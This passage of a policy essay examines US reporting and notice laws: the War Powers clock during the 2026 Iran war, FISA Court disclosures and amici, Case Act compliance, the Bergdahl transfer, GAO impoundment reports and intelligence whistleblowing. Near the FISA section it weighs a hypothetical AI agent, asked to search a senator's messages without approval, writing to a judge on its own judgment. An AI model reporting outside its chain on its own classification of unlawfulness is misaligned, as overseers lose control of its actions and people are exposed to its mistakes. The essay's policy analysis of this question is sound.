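In 2011 President Obama reported US air strikes in Libya as part of a NATO operation. The strikes continued after the 60 days ran out, and his administration argued that they no longer amounted to hostilities. Its reasons were that US forces had a limited, supporting role and faced little danger, that the fighting was unlikely to escalate without ground troops, and that the United States was using only limited force, including occasional drone strikes. The administration adopted this position even though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed.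 The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved legislation, with strong support from both parties, stating that the strikes were hostilities.

The Trump administration used a similar argument for its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. It reported the first strike, on September 2, 2025, to Congress. In November an unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the campaign did not count as hostilities because most of the strikes were carried out by drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans. The distance protected Americans just as well in September. Just Security points out that the administration must have considered the first strikes hostilities, since neither of the other two triggers for a report could have applied when US forces had not entered another country or enlarged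 a force there.

Under the official's argument, the time limit applies only if American personnel are in danger. On that reading, a president could fight for years with remotely operated or autonomous weapons without triggering the limit, however many people the weapons killed. As armed forces use such weapons for more of their fighting, this definition would exempt more of it from the limit.

Presidents can also accept that some fighting was hostilities and then declare it finished. The Reagan administration treated its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate events, and sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed. By filing several reports, it could restart the 60-day clock with each exchange of fire in a conflict that lasted at least ten months. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this approach "salami slicing", and President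 Biden also used it for repeated air strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

### Iran in 2026

The war with Iran has been much larger than these earlier cases, and the administration has used several of the same arguments.

| Date (2026) | Event | Effect on the 60-day clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 28 | US and Israeli forces attack Iran | A report is due within 48 hours |
| March 2 | Trump sends the report | The 60 days run until May 1 |
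| April 7 | Trump announces a ceasefire | The administration later treats hostilities as over from this date |
| April 13 | The US blockade of Iran begins | The administration files no new public report |
| May 1 | Trump tells Congress that hostilities "have terminated" | The administration says it has met the deadline |
| June 12 and 29 | Trump reports new strikes | Each report could start another 60 days |
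| July 10 | Trump reports strikes that began on July 7 | Another 60 days run until about September 8 |

Trump sent the letter of May 1 on the sixtieth day. In it, he wrote that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7 but that the threat from Iran "remains significant", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). He told reporters the same day that every other president had considered the law "totally unconstitutional". That is wrong, since the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1980 that Congress could impose the 60-day limit. Trump did not claim in the letter that the law was unconstitutional.

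The letter did not mention the blockade, though the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war in the *Prize Cases* of the Civil War era. On April 19 a US destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian-flagged ship, the *Toushka*, which marines then seized. Trump's statement about exchanges of fire may still be literally true if nobody on the ship fired back. According to Just Security, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on May 5 that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. But Anderson dates the attacks to the first two days of Project Freedom, an operation to protect commercial shipping that began on May 4. If Anderson is right, the attacks do not contradict the letter, because they came after it.

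Anderson's main objection applies no matter who fired at whom, because the clock covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones. The executive branch has long defined imminent hostilities as a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. It is hard to see how sailors enforcing a blockade could have avoided that risk while the president was threatening to resume the war.

The administration was also inconsistent about whether the later operations were separate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Project Freedom "separate and distinct" from the original campaign, which implied that the old clock did not apply to it. But by May 8, the administration had not publicly filed the new report that a separate operation would seem to require.

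The administration began filing new reports in June. The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project lists letters of June 12, June 29 and July 10, each describing US strikes as a response to particular Iranian attacks. Each letter is dated three days after the first strike it describes, so all three seem to have missed the 48-hour deadline. A late report does not give the president more time, because the 60-day clock starts when the report was due.

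The July letter followed the collapse of a memorandum the two governments had signed in June to preserve the ceasefire. Trump described the latest strikes as limited and defensive, but also wrote that US forces were ready for further action until Iran's government ceased to be a threat, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). That condition is hard to reconcile with a short, separate operation. At a Senate hearing, the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski objected that a president could use a temporary ceasefire to end the War Powers clock "just at the moment that it becomes legally inconvenient". Hegseth answered that the president had enough authority under Article II of the Constitution, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026).

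Even counting from the July letter, the 60 days ended in early September. The war was still going on in November, without authorisation from Congress.

### What the notices changed

The reporting system arguably works. Most presidents comply with the reporting rules most of the time, according to Just Security, and their letters give Congress a public record that it can use against them. In the letter of May 1, the president conceded that hostilities had begun on February 28, an admission that presidents usually avoid. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, said at a session summarised by Brookings that a court could rely on this admission without having to define hostilities itself.

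Congress also voted repeatedly on the war. In May a concurrent resolution failed in the House on a tie. In June both chambers passed one, the Senate by 50 votes to 48, the first time they had used the 1973 procedure successfully. AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports a 220–204 vote in September. By then, members had put their positions on record several times before the congressional elections. Trump's party lost those elections heavily, and he acknowledged that unhappiness about the war had contributed.

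The notices probably contributed little to this. The bombing of Iran was public knowledge without a letter from the president, and members can propose a withdrawal resolution without waiting for a report. Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reports that some Democrats even feared Republican leaders would use the May letter to block votes by arguing that there were no hostilities left to end. A 48-hour report is more useful when the military action is less conspicuous. In March, for example, Trump reported military action against drug cartels in Ecuador, which members could easily have missed during the first days of the Iran war.

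Critics of the system can point out that Trump ignored the concurrent resolution passed in June and later resumed the bombing. The day after passing it, the Senate also rejected a similar joint resolution that would have been binding if it had become law, perhaps because senators find it easier to criticise a war than to order its end. Roll Call reported that two Republicans changed their votes after a meeting at which Trump complained about the first result. The two argued that they were giving him room to negotiate with Iran.

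The votes also fell far short of the two-thirds majorities that *Chadha* in practice requires, because Congress must be able to override a veto. A majority of the House, 220 members, supported the September resolution, but an override with the same number voting would have taken 283. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported that the Senate rejected a resolution later that month by 50 votes to 49, with four Republicans in favour. An override there would have taken 66 votes.

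Anderson thinks it is too early to call the law irrelevant. Presidents adjust the pace and scope of operations so they can plausibly claim to comply, and they need more help from Congress as a war continues. The administration had asked for $87.6 billion in extra funding by July. That need gives Congress real power, as when it forced Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia by cutting off the money. But this power comes from control of spending and would exist without any 48-hour report.

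A president can also treat funding as authorisation for a war. In 2000 the Justice Department concluded that the extra money Congress had approved for the 1999 Kosovo campaign could satisfy the Resolution even without words authorising the war. Murkowski asked Hegseth whether the administration would treat the Iran money in the same way, and he said he would consult his lawyers. Congress tried to rule this out in the Resolution by providing that a law authorises hostilities only if it does so specifically. It could remove the doubt by stating in the funding bill that the money does not authorise hostilities.

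*Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?* (Zengerle, 2026) reported after the elections that Trump insisted he had won the war but also said it would continue. Congress could put pressure on him but could not end the war alone. Later in November Robert Kuttner wrote in the *American Prospect* that members of both parties were working on a deal to trade other military funding for a quick end to the war, according to RealClearPolitics' *Will Congress End the Iran War?* (2026).

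On this evidence, notice is useful for small or obscure deployments but does little to stop a large war that a president is determined to fight. Two reform bills from the Biden years would define hostilities, shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and add a stronger consequence, an automatic cut-off of money for operations that break the rules. An official who spent money after the cut-off could violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which prohibits spending that Congress has not funded. Officials would therefore have a personal reason to read the definition of hostilities carefully, even if the president preferred a looser one.

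### What a machine could trigger

Software with access to military records could do some of this work well. It could log the shots at the *Toushka*, draft a report to Congress without a three-day wait, and start counting the days. If Congress had received such a log on May 1, Trump would have found it harder to send a letter that left out the blockade. But the log would not have resolved the main legal dispute, over whether a blockade during a ceasefire counts as hostilities.

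Congress can make a trigger easier to automate by writing it in terms of events. In 2023 it added a duty to report incidents in which US forces are involved in an attack, whether attacking or defending, if the older rules do not already require a report. Software could apply that test more easily than the "hostilities" test. But the new duty does not start the 60-day clock, so presidents have less reason to dispute its wording. If Congress made the legality of a war depend on the word "attack", government lawyers would probably define it narrowly too.

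Somebody other than the president could also apply the test. In June 2026 US government watchdogs began a legally required review of the Iran war and acknowledged that it had lasted more than 60 days, while officials still maintained that hostilities had ended (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*). The watchdogs could not order a withdrawal, but they did not have to accept the administration's account of when the war had ended.

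An AI agent monitoring the 60-day limit would need someone to define "hostilities." If its developers had used the State Department's 1975 definition, it might have stopped counting at the ceasefire and had nothing to report in May. With the House committee's 1973 explanation, it would have kept counting and reported a violation as soon as the deadline passed. Congress could settle the question by defining the term in the statute, but the president could veto that bill too.

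## The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court: government disclosures and outside advisers

The president's own lawyers decide whether the White House owes Congress a 48-hour report, but the government normally needs a judge's approval before it starts foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. It must also report any mistakes it later finds to the judge. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) for this purpose in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA), after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on Americans because of their political views. The court usually hears only from the government, but since 2015 it has had a panel of outside advisers, or amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who help the court without being parties to the case.

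### How the court works when only the government appears

The chief justice chooses the court's eleven judges from the federal district courts, and each may serve up to seven years. When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected spy, a federal officer submits an application under oath, with the Attorney General's approval. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target is using or about to use the phone or account. Because the government does not tell the target about the application, no one argues against it.

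If the judge denies an application, the government may appeal to the three-judge Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, but it cannot take the same application to another FISC judge. If the judge approves the application, there is no opposing party to appeal.

The court has a different job under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate order for each target. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a "certification" with their rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what they collected. The judge approved the rules and never saw most of the targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical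 Transparency Report* (2026). The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with these targets, and the FBI could search for them without a warrant.

A company that receives a directive, which is an order to help the government, can challenge it before the court. These challenges are among the few proceedings there in which the government faces an opponent that has its own interests to defend.

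Some House Republicans have called the court a "rubber stamp", The Record reports, and one set of figures seems to support them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that 250 of its final applications in 2025 included requests for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and made changes in only eight.

The government must send the court a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the judges do much of their work on these drafts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts includes the drafts in its yearly figures on the court. For 2025 it counted 257 proposals for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. Judges changed or refused almost two in five, up from about a quarter in 2024. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge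 of the court, has put the usual share of modified applications at about one in five, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

Boasberg says judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will use a particular computer. A careful judge can think of that question from the application alone, but would find it much harder to notice that the FBI had left out a fact.

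### The duty to correct mistakes

Under Rule 13 of the court's rules of procedure, if the government discovers that it misstated or omitted a material fact, it must immediately tell the judge in writing and correct the error. It must also report immediately if it discovers that it carried out surveillance in a way that the court did not authorise or that broke the law. In both cases it must explain what happened, what it will change, and what it proposes to do with any information it should not have.

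According to ODNI, the court requires the government to report every compliance incident it identifies. The judge can then hold a hearing, order the government to fix the problem, or limit or end the surveillance. This gives Rule 13 more force than the president's duty to report illegal intelligence activity to the congressional committees, because the judge can stop surveillance that the government wants. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which Congress passed in April 2024, added a requirement that any official who commits intentional misconduct before the court face at least suspension without pay or removal.

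The duty begins only when the government "discovers" a problem, and the government also judges how serious it is. This arrangement can fail badly, as it did in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI wiretapped Page under four successive FISC orders in 2016 and 2017. In July 2018, about ten months after the last order expired, the Justice Department sent the court a Rule 13 letter admitting that the applications had left out relevant information, but maintaining that they had still contained enough evidence to support the orders.

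In December 2019 the department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for another agency, when Page had given information to the CIA. The Justice Department then conceded that at least the last two of the four orders had lacked a sufficient basis. The earlier letter to the judge had therefore included some of the missing facts but stated the wrong conclusion.

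The court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent this from happening again. In January 2020 Boasberg, who had just become presiding judge, appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, as an amicus to assess the FBI's answer. Some Republicans objected because Kris had publicly defended the FBI's handling of the Page applications. Kris nevertheless told the court within days that the FBI's proposed reforms did not go far enough. In March the court ordered further changes and barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping to prepare applications.

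Kris improved the remedy but had no part in finding the errors. The inspector general found them by comparing the applications with the FBI's files, which an amicus would not normally see. An AI system with access to those files might have found several of the omissions before a judge approved the applications, because the files already contained much of the missing information.

Violations of the rules for searching Section 702 data are easier for software to catch. Under RISAA, an FBI employee who searches the data for an American must normally get approval from a supervisor or lawyer first. The FBI must record the search term, the date, the employee's name and the written reason. A program could flag a search with no approval and draft a report to the court the same day, though the Justice Department would still be responsible for the report. RISAA ordered a study of technology for monitoring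 the FBI's systems in real time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

### How the court appoints an outside adviser

Before 2015, the court decided some major legal questions after hearing only from the government. It had repeatedly approved the collection of most Americans' phone records, which the public learned about from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. In August of that year, President Obama proposed having someone argue against the government in appropriate cases. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 created the amicus procedure, a weaker version of that idea in which the court controls almost every step.

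The presiding judges of the FISC and the Court of Review choose a panel of at least five outside advisers and may take suggestions from anyone. Panel members must have expertise in privacy and civil liberties, intelligence collection, communications technology or another useful field, and must be eligible to see classified information. The panel had twelve members as of 2023, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* by EPIC, a privacy research group.

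A judge must appoint someone from the panel if, in the court's opinion, an application presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge issues a finding that an appointment is not appropriate. In any other matter, the court may appoint an individual or organisation to help, even if the help is purely technical. For example, an engineer who is not on the panel could explain how a new interception method works.

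An amicus may see the applications, earlier rulings and other materials that the court considers relevant to the task. The amicus may see classified material only with the necessary clearance and only if access is consistent with "the national security of the United States". The government need not provide legally privileged material, and the court can still speak to the government without the amicus.

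Finally, an amicus who loses cannot appeal. The FISC decides whether to send a question of law to the Court of Review, and it may do so even when the government has won. In February 2016, it sent a question about a device that records the digits a person dials. Some of those digits, such as a bank account number typed in after a call connects, can reveal the content of a communication. In its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016), the Court of Review appointed Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer in private practice, to help with the question. The court ruled for the government that April.

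RISAA changed several of these steps, partly to strengthen the amici and partly to confine them.

| Step | Under the 2015 law | Since April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the court must normally appoint | A novel or significant interpretation of the law | Also any Section 702 certification or procedures, unless this is inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay |
| Who | An individual from the panel | One or more people from the panel; for Section 702, preferably someone who knows both privacy and intelligence collection |
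| Task | Arguments for privacy, technical information and other relevant help | The same, but only on the specific issues that the court identifies |
| Deadline | None specifically for cases with amici | 60 days for Section 702 rulings, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Appeal | Only if the court refers a question | No change |

RISAA also created a separate role that may catch more factual errors. The presiding judge must now designate lawyers to review applications for surveillance of Americans under FISA's ordinary procedure. These lawyers give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses, and recommend approval, denial or changes. They review the facts even when the law is settled, as it was in the Page applications. But they too start from what the government has submitted, so they might still have missed the altered email.

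The same law opened the court's hearings to twelve members of Congress: the party leaders, and the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence and judiciary committees. Each may send up to two staff members instead. The Gang of Eight has no right to send staff when a president briefs it on covert action, so congressional staff may now be able to follow the court's secret cases more closely than covert operations.

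The two courts made seven amicus appointments in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The five appointees were Zwillinger, Kris, Amy Jeffress, W. Kirby Mayo and Steven Lane. The office counts each appointment separately, even if two people work on the same case or one person follows a case to the Court of Review, so there may have been fewer than seven disputes. The Surveillance Court received 352 applications that year, not counting Section 702 certifications, and never issued a finding that an amicus would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Judges appear to appoint amici when the law expects it, but they rarely consider a question novel enough to call for one.

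### What happened when somebody argued back

The most important case with amici concerned the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. In January 2018 Congress required agencies to record each search term they used to look for an American. The FBI proposed to record all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans, and did not require staff to write down why they expected a search to find anything useful. The court appointed amici, who argued that these procedures were inadequate.

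Boasberg largely agreed in October 2018, holding that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and, given how the FBI had applied them, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The government itself had disclosed much of the evidence. In March 2017, for example, the FBI went against the advice of its general counsel's office and ran searches on more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers belonging to people with access to FBI buildings and systems.

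The government appealed. In July 2019 the Court of Review agreed that the FBI had to record which search terms concerned Americans, but it did not decide the constitutional question. The FBI rewrote its procedures, and the FISC approved them in September. The Rule 13 reports had supplied the facts, and the amici had helped the judge see their legal significance.

FBI searches for Americans later fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary from the privacy group anoni.net. But in testimony published in January 2026, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, pointed out that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches and that the real number could be much higher. The same kind of record-keeping was at issue in 2018. A court can order an agency to keep records, but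 it usually has to rely on the agency to notice when they are incomplete.

Amici have also helped the court with newer questions. A January 2025 opinion concerned an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique. The court appointed an amicus on the legal issues, then denied the application because the FBI had not established probable cause, according to ODNI. Amici took part in the 2025 review of Section 702 as well, which raised questions about using the law against drug traffickers. The court approved a certification for that purpose in April, according to ODNI's annual report.

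In another dispute, a company whose name is still secret challenged a government directive under Section 702, arguing that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" as the law defined one. The FISC agreed in 2022. The Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023 and added that Congress could amend the law if the ruling had left an unintended gap.

Within a year, Congress passed RISAA, which extended the definition to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. This gave the government a broader power than the one it had lost when the company won its case. Goitein objects that the new wording covers "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

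### Whether amici should have more power

Reformers think the court still hears too little opposition. They want judges to appoint amici in more kinds of cases, let them see everything the government has given the court, and allow them to appeal. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment that would have expanded the amici's role and access to information. The Justice Department opposed the amendment, and the bill it amended never became law.

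Defenders of the present system worry about delay, since a wiretap may be useless if it starts a month late. The exception for "undue delay" and the 60-day limit in RISAA reflect that concern. Defenders also worry that each additional person who reads a file could leak it, and they point to existing safeguards. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026), from the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, credits RISAA with more than 50 reforms that protect civil liberties and improve the FBI's compliance.

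The argument about delay is persuasive for an urgent wiretap of one suspect, but much weaker for a certification that the government knows it must renew every year. The concern about leaks also seems a weak reason to withhold documents from an amicus who has already passed a security check and is working on the case. An amicus who sees only what the judge considers relevant will find it hard to point out that something relevant is missing.

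Giving an amicus the right to appeal is more difficult, because an adviser does not have the kind of injury that standing requires. The Congressional Research Service thinks legislation probably could not remove this obstacle. Draft bills in 2023 would have let amici ask the FISC to refer a question to the Court of Review, but this may also raise constitutional problems. A more modest reform would require the judge to explain in writing why a question does not deserve review. This would make it harder for a judge to drop an important question, and it would not make the amicus a party.

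### Section 702 since June 2026

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. RISAA had extended it only to April, and a short extension then moved the date to June. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had turned against another extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and political ally, to oversee the intelligence agencies.

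The surveillance continued anyway because the FISC had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the law allows existing orders to run until they expire. Companies must still obey the directives they receive, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

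Two bills introduced before Section 702 lapsed represent the main choices. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) says that H.R. 8035 would extend the section unchanged. S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the data for Americans and would narrow the definition of the companies that must help. Neither has become law. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan in November to renew the section through the annual defence bill before January, when a Democratic majority that might reform it takes over. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan, and Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. In mid-November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and at the start of December the section remained expired.

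The amicus rules are in a different part of FISA and did not expire. But the rule that the court should normally appoint amici for Section 702 certifications will have nothing to apply to if Congress does not restore the section.

The public also does not know what the court decided in March. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner asked the administration in April to publish the order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. RISAA limits the declassification review of any FISC opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law to 180 days. If the March order contains one, that deadline passed in September.

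In June Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley also urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio, as an alternative to new legislation, to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, that would authorise surveillance to fill the gap. Surveillance based only on a president's order would presumably not go before the FISC, so Rule 13 would not require the government to correct its errors before a judge.

### Advising a judge and raising an alarm

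Suppose an AI agent that searches surveillance data for the FBI is told to look up a senator's messages without the required approval. The amicus procedure would be of little use to it, because an amicus works on a matter already before the court, at a judge's request, and may address only the issues the judge has identified. The court could perhaps ask an AI system for technical advice on similar terms, but that system would be answering the judge's questions and would have no reason to know about the senator.

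Rule 13 is closer to what an AI report would need. It requires an immediate report when somebody discovers new facts. The judge who approved the surveillance also keeps the power to enforce the order, so the report would reach a court that can act on it, whereas the lawyers who disclosed the ICE memo had no such judge to write to.

Rule 13 puts the duty on "the government", which in practice means the Justice Department's lawyers, but the FBI agent who gave the instruction, or a supervisor, might never tell them. Congress could require the FBI's systems to send the court a copy of every search for a member of Congress that lacks the necessary approval. Software can recognise such searches, so nobody at the FBI would have to decide whether to report them. Letting the AI agent write to the judge whenever it classified an instruction as unlawful would be a larger step, because the judge would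 also have to deal with the AI agent's mistakes.

Either kind of report would work only for surveillance that the court supervises. When President George W. Bush authorised warrantless interception in 2001, the government did not apply to the court. It told the presiding judge about the programme in early 2002, but the judge could do little without an application to rule on. The judge's successor restricted the use of the programme's results in other FISA applications, but the interception continued.

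## When the official who must report does not

Presidents send Congress most of the war powers reports they owe, but air strikes are hard to hide. Executive agreements are a harder test of a notice law because most are obscure. These are binding international agreements that a president makes without asking the Senate to approve a treaty. Since 1972, the Case Act has required the State Department to send them to Congress, originally within 60 days after they took effect.

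### How often notices are missing or late

Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, measured how well the department had complied. They sued the department under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of the cover memos that accompany these reports. The department told the court that these were all the unclassified memos it had sent to Congress from January 1989 to January 2017. The researchers then searched two government databases and a private one for agreements that had no memo, and found 2,361, or 29% of the 8,050 agreements they knew of. The share was 17% for defence agreements, 45% for finance, trade and investment, and 49% for law enforcement. One of the missing memos concerned the 2014 agreement that kept nearly 10,000 US troops in Afghanistan.

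Some of the 2,361 did not need a report. In a random sample of 92, the researchers judged that 31% were treaties, nonbinding documents or other papers the law did not cover, and that perhaps another 20% were too minor to count. If the same proportions held for all 2,361, more than 1,100 reports would still be missing.

The department may also have sent some reports and lost its copies. It had misfiled the memo on Afghanistan, for example, and found others when staff moved offices. The study therefore cannot always distinguish reports that were never sent from those whose copies were lost. But a department that does not know which reports it has sent will not notice when one is missing.

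The evidence on lateness is clearer. The department's own database marked about 40% of agreements from 2006 to 2013 as late. Congress has since tightened the law, and since September 2023 the department has had to report monthly and include important nonbinding commitments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and commitments late between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO started from what the department had reported, so it could not count anything the department never reported.

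Agencies have 15 days to give the State Department a new agreement. Most of their reasons for missing that deadline were mundane, such as slow post, staff turnover and clerical errors. The department's computer system does not record which agency made an agreement or when the agency handed it over, and neither will a new online portal planned for 2026. Fairly simple software could do this, because checking whether 15 days have passed takes no legal judgment.

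Better software would not make officials report if they prefer not to. Duncan Hollis, a law professor at Temple University, says the second Trump administration has repeatedly flouted the Case Act, according to a July 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute. The commentary proposes that a late report should automatically freeze the money for carrying out the agreement until Congress votes to release it. Congress has twice tried a weaker version, in which the freeze ended as soon as the late report arrived.

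### The Bergdahl exchange

In 2014 the Obama administration deliberately skipped a notice that Congress had made a condition of funding. On May 31 the Defense Department sent five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held since 2009. The law required the Secretary of Defense to notify eight congressional committees at least 30 days before such a transfer. The Secretary's letters were dated May 31, the day of the transfer. Committee leaders got phone calls that day and the next, and received the letters on June 2.

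Nine Republican senators asked GAO whether the transfer was legal. GAO's *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (August 2014) found that the department had broken two laws. Congress had barred the department from spending money on a transfer "except in accordance with" the section containing the notice rule. Because the department did not give the required notice, it had no money it could lawfully use for the transfer, so the $988,400 it spent also violated the Anti-Deficiency Act.

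The department argued that the transfer was lawful even without notice, because the Secretary had made the required security findings. GAO replied that this reading would make the notice rule meaningless. The department also argued that giving notice would have interfered with the president's constitutional duty to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional argument.

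President Obama said he had been worried about Bergdahl's health and had "seized that opportunity", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Obama broke the law in Bergdahl release deal, GAO report says*. A month's warning to eight committees might well have wrecked the deal, but that does not explain why the administration could not have told just the committees' leaders a few days earlier.

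The Miami Herald reported that the Bergdahl case was the first time the department had skipped the 30-day notice, and that GAO's opinion did not have the force of law. The House voted in September to condemn the failure, but nobody was prosecuted. The War Powers reform bills rely on the same threat of an Anti-Deficiency Act violation to make officials careful. The Bergdahl case suggests that this threat is weak when the president wants something done quickly, because the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, answers to the president.

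### The Comptroller General

GAO examined the Bergdahl exchange because senators asked it to. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires GAO's head, the Comptroller General, to report to Congress without being asked. This makes the Comptroller General a backup reporter, someone the law entitles to report when the official with the primary duty has not.

The act concerns money that Congress has approved and the president does not want to spend. A president who wants to cancel such funding must send Congress a "special message" and may then hold the money for up to 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress has not passed a law cancelling the funding by then, the president must release it. A president may also delay spending for a few limited reasons, but must again send Congress a special message.

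GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* lists the Comptroller General's duties under the act. The Comptroller General reviews each special message and tells Congress if the president has mislabelled a cancellation as a delay. If the president withholds money without sending a message, the Comptroller General must report that to Congress. By law, this report has the same effect as the message the president should have sent, so a president cannot avoid the act's procedures by not sending one.

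The Comptroller General can also sue in the federal district court in Washington to have the money released. Before suing, the Comptroller General must send Congress an explanation and then wait 25 days of congressional session, according to PolicyRisk's *Suits by Comptroller General*.

GAO has used its reporting power against the second Trump administration several times. It found violations involving electric vehicle charging stations and Energy Department funds. It also found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had illegally withheld money for assistance programmes. In that case, GAO noted, the administration had sent Congress no special message, so Congress received only the backup report.

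In September 2026 the president did send a message, but too late for Congress to act on it. On Friday, September 25, Trump proposed cancelling about $810 million, five days before the money expired and with the House in recess until after the elections. The cuts came from 11 accounts and affected immigrant services and diversity programmes, among others, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). The following Tuesday, GAO published its review of the message and reaffirmed that such late cancellations, known as "pocket rescissions", are illegal.

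The White House says the 1974 act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly prohibit them. Its budget director, Russ Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan". According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the opinion would probably have no practical effect unless GAO went to court. Even then, GAO would have to wait 25 days to sue, much longer than the five days Trump had left.

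GAO has been reluctant to sue. It has sued once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the government released the money. A spokesperson told MeriTalk, a technology news site, that a lawsuit remained a "last resort". This reluctance matters more because courts have made it harder for anyone else to sue. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that only the Comptroller General could sue under the act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The judges later amended their opinion, and Columbia Law School's *Appropriated, but Unobligated* describes the question as unsettled.

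The following month the Supreme Court let the administration cancel more than $4 billion in foreign aid. It said the government had shown well enough for that early stage that the act did not allow the lawsuit, but that this was not a final ruling. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that states and others have sued over the 2026 cancellation anyway.

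The Comptroller General's position is also less secure than it was. The last Comptroller General finished a 15-year term in December 2025, and the president nominates the successor, with advice from congressional leaders. *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the vacancy as a chance for Congress "to reassert itself, or retreat further".

### Urgent concerns in the intelligence agencies

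The Comptroller General works mostly with budgets and published rules. For secret intelligence work, Congress created another backup in 1998. It lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing from inside the executive branch. The term covers a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, and retaliation against someone for reporting, but not a disagreement about policy.

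The procedure for complaints to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who works alongside the Director of National Intelligence, has these steps:

| Step | Deadline | How the director can stall it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, sends it to the director | 14 days | The director has no formal role yet |
| The director forwards a credible complaint to both intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days | By disputing that it is an urgent concern, as happened in 2019 |
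| If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees, after telling the director and getting instructions on security | None | By not giving the instructions |

A credible complaint should therefore reach the committees within 21 days. The law does not let the director reject the complaint. It also bars courts from reviewing what the director and inspector general do, so an employee cannot ask a judge to enforce the deadlines.

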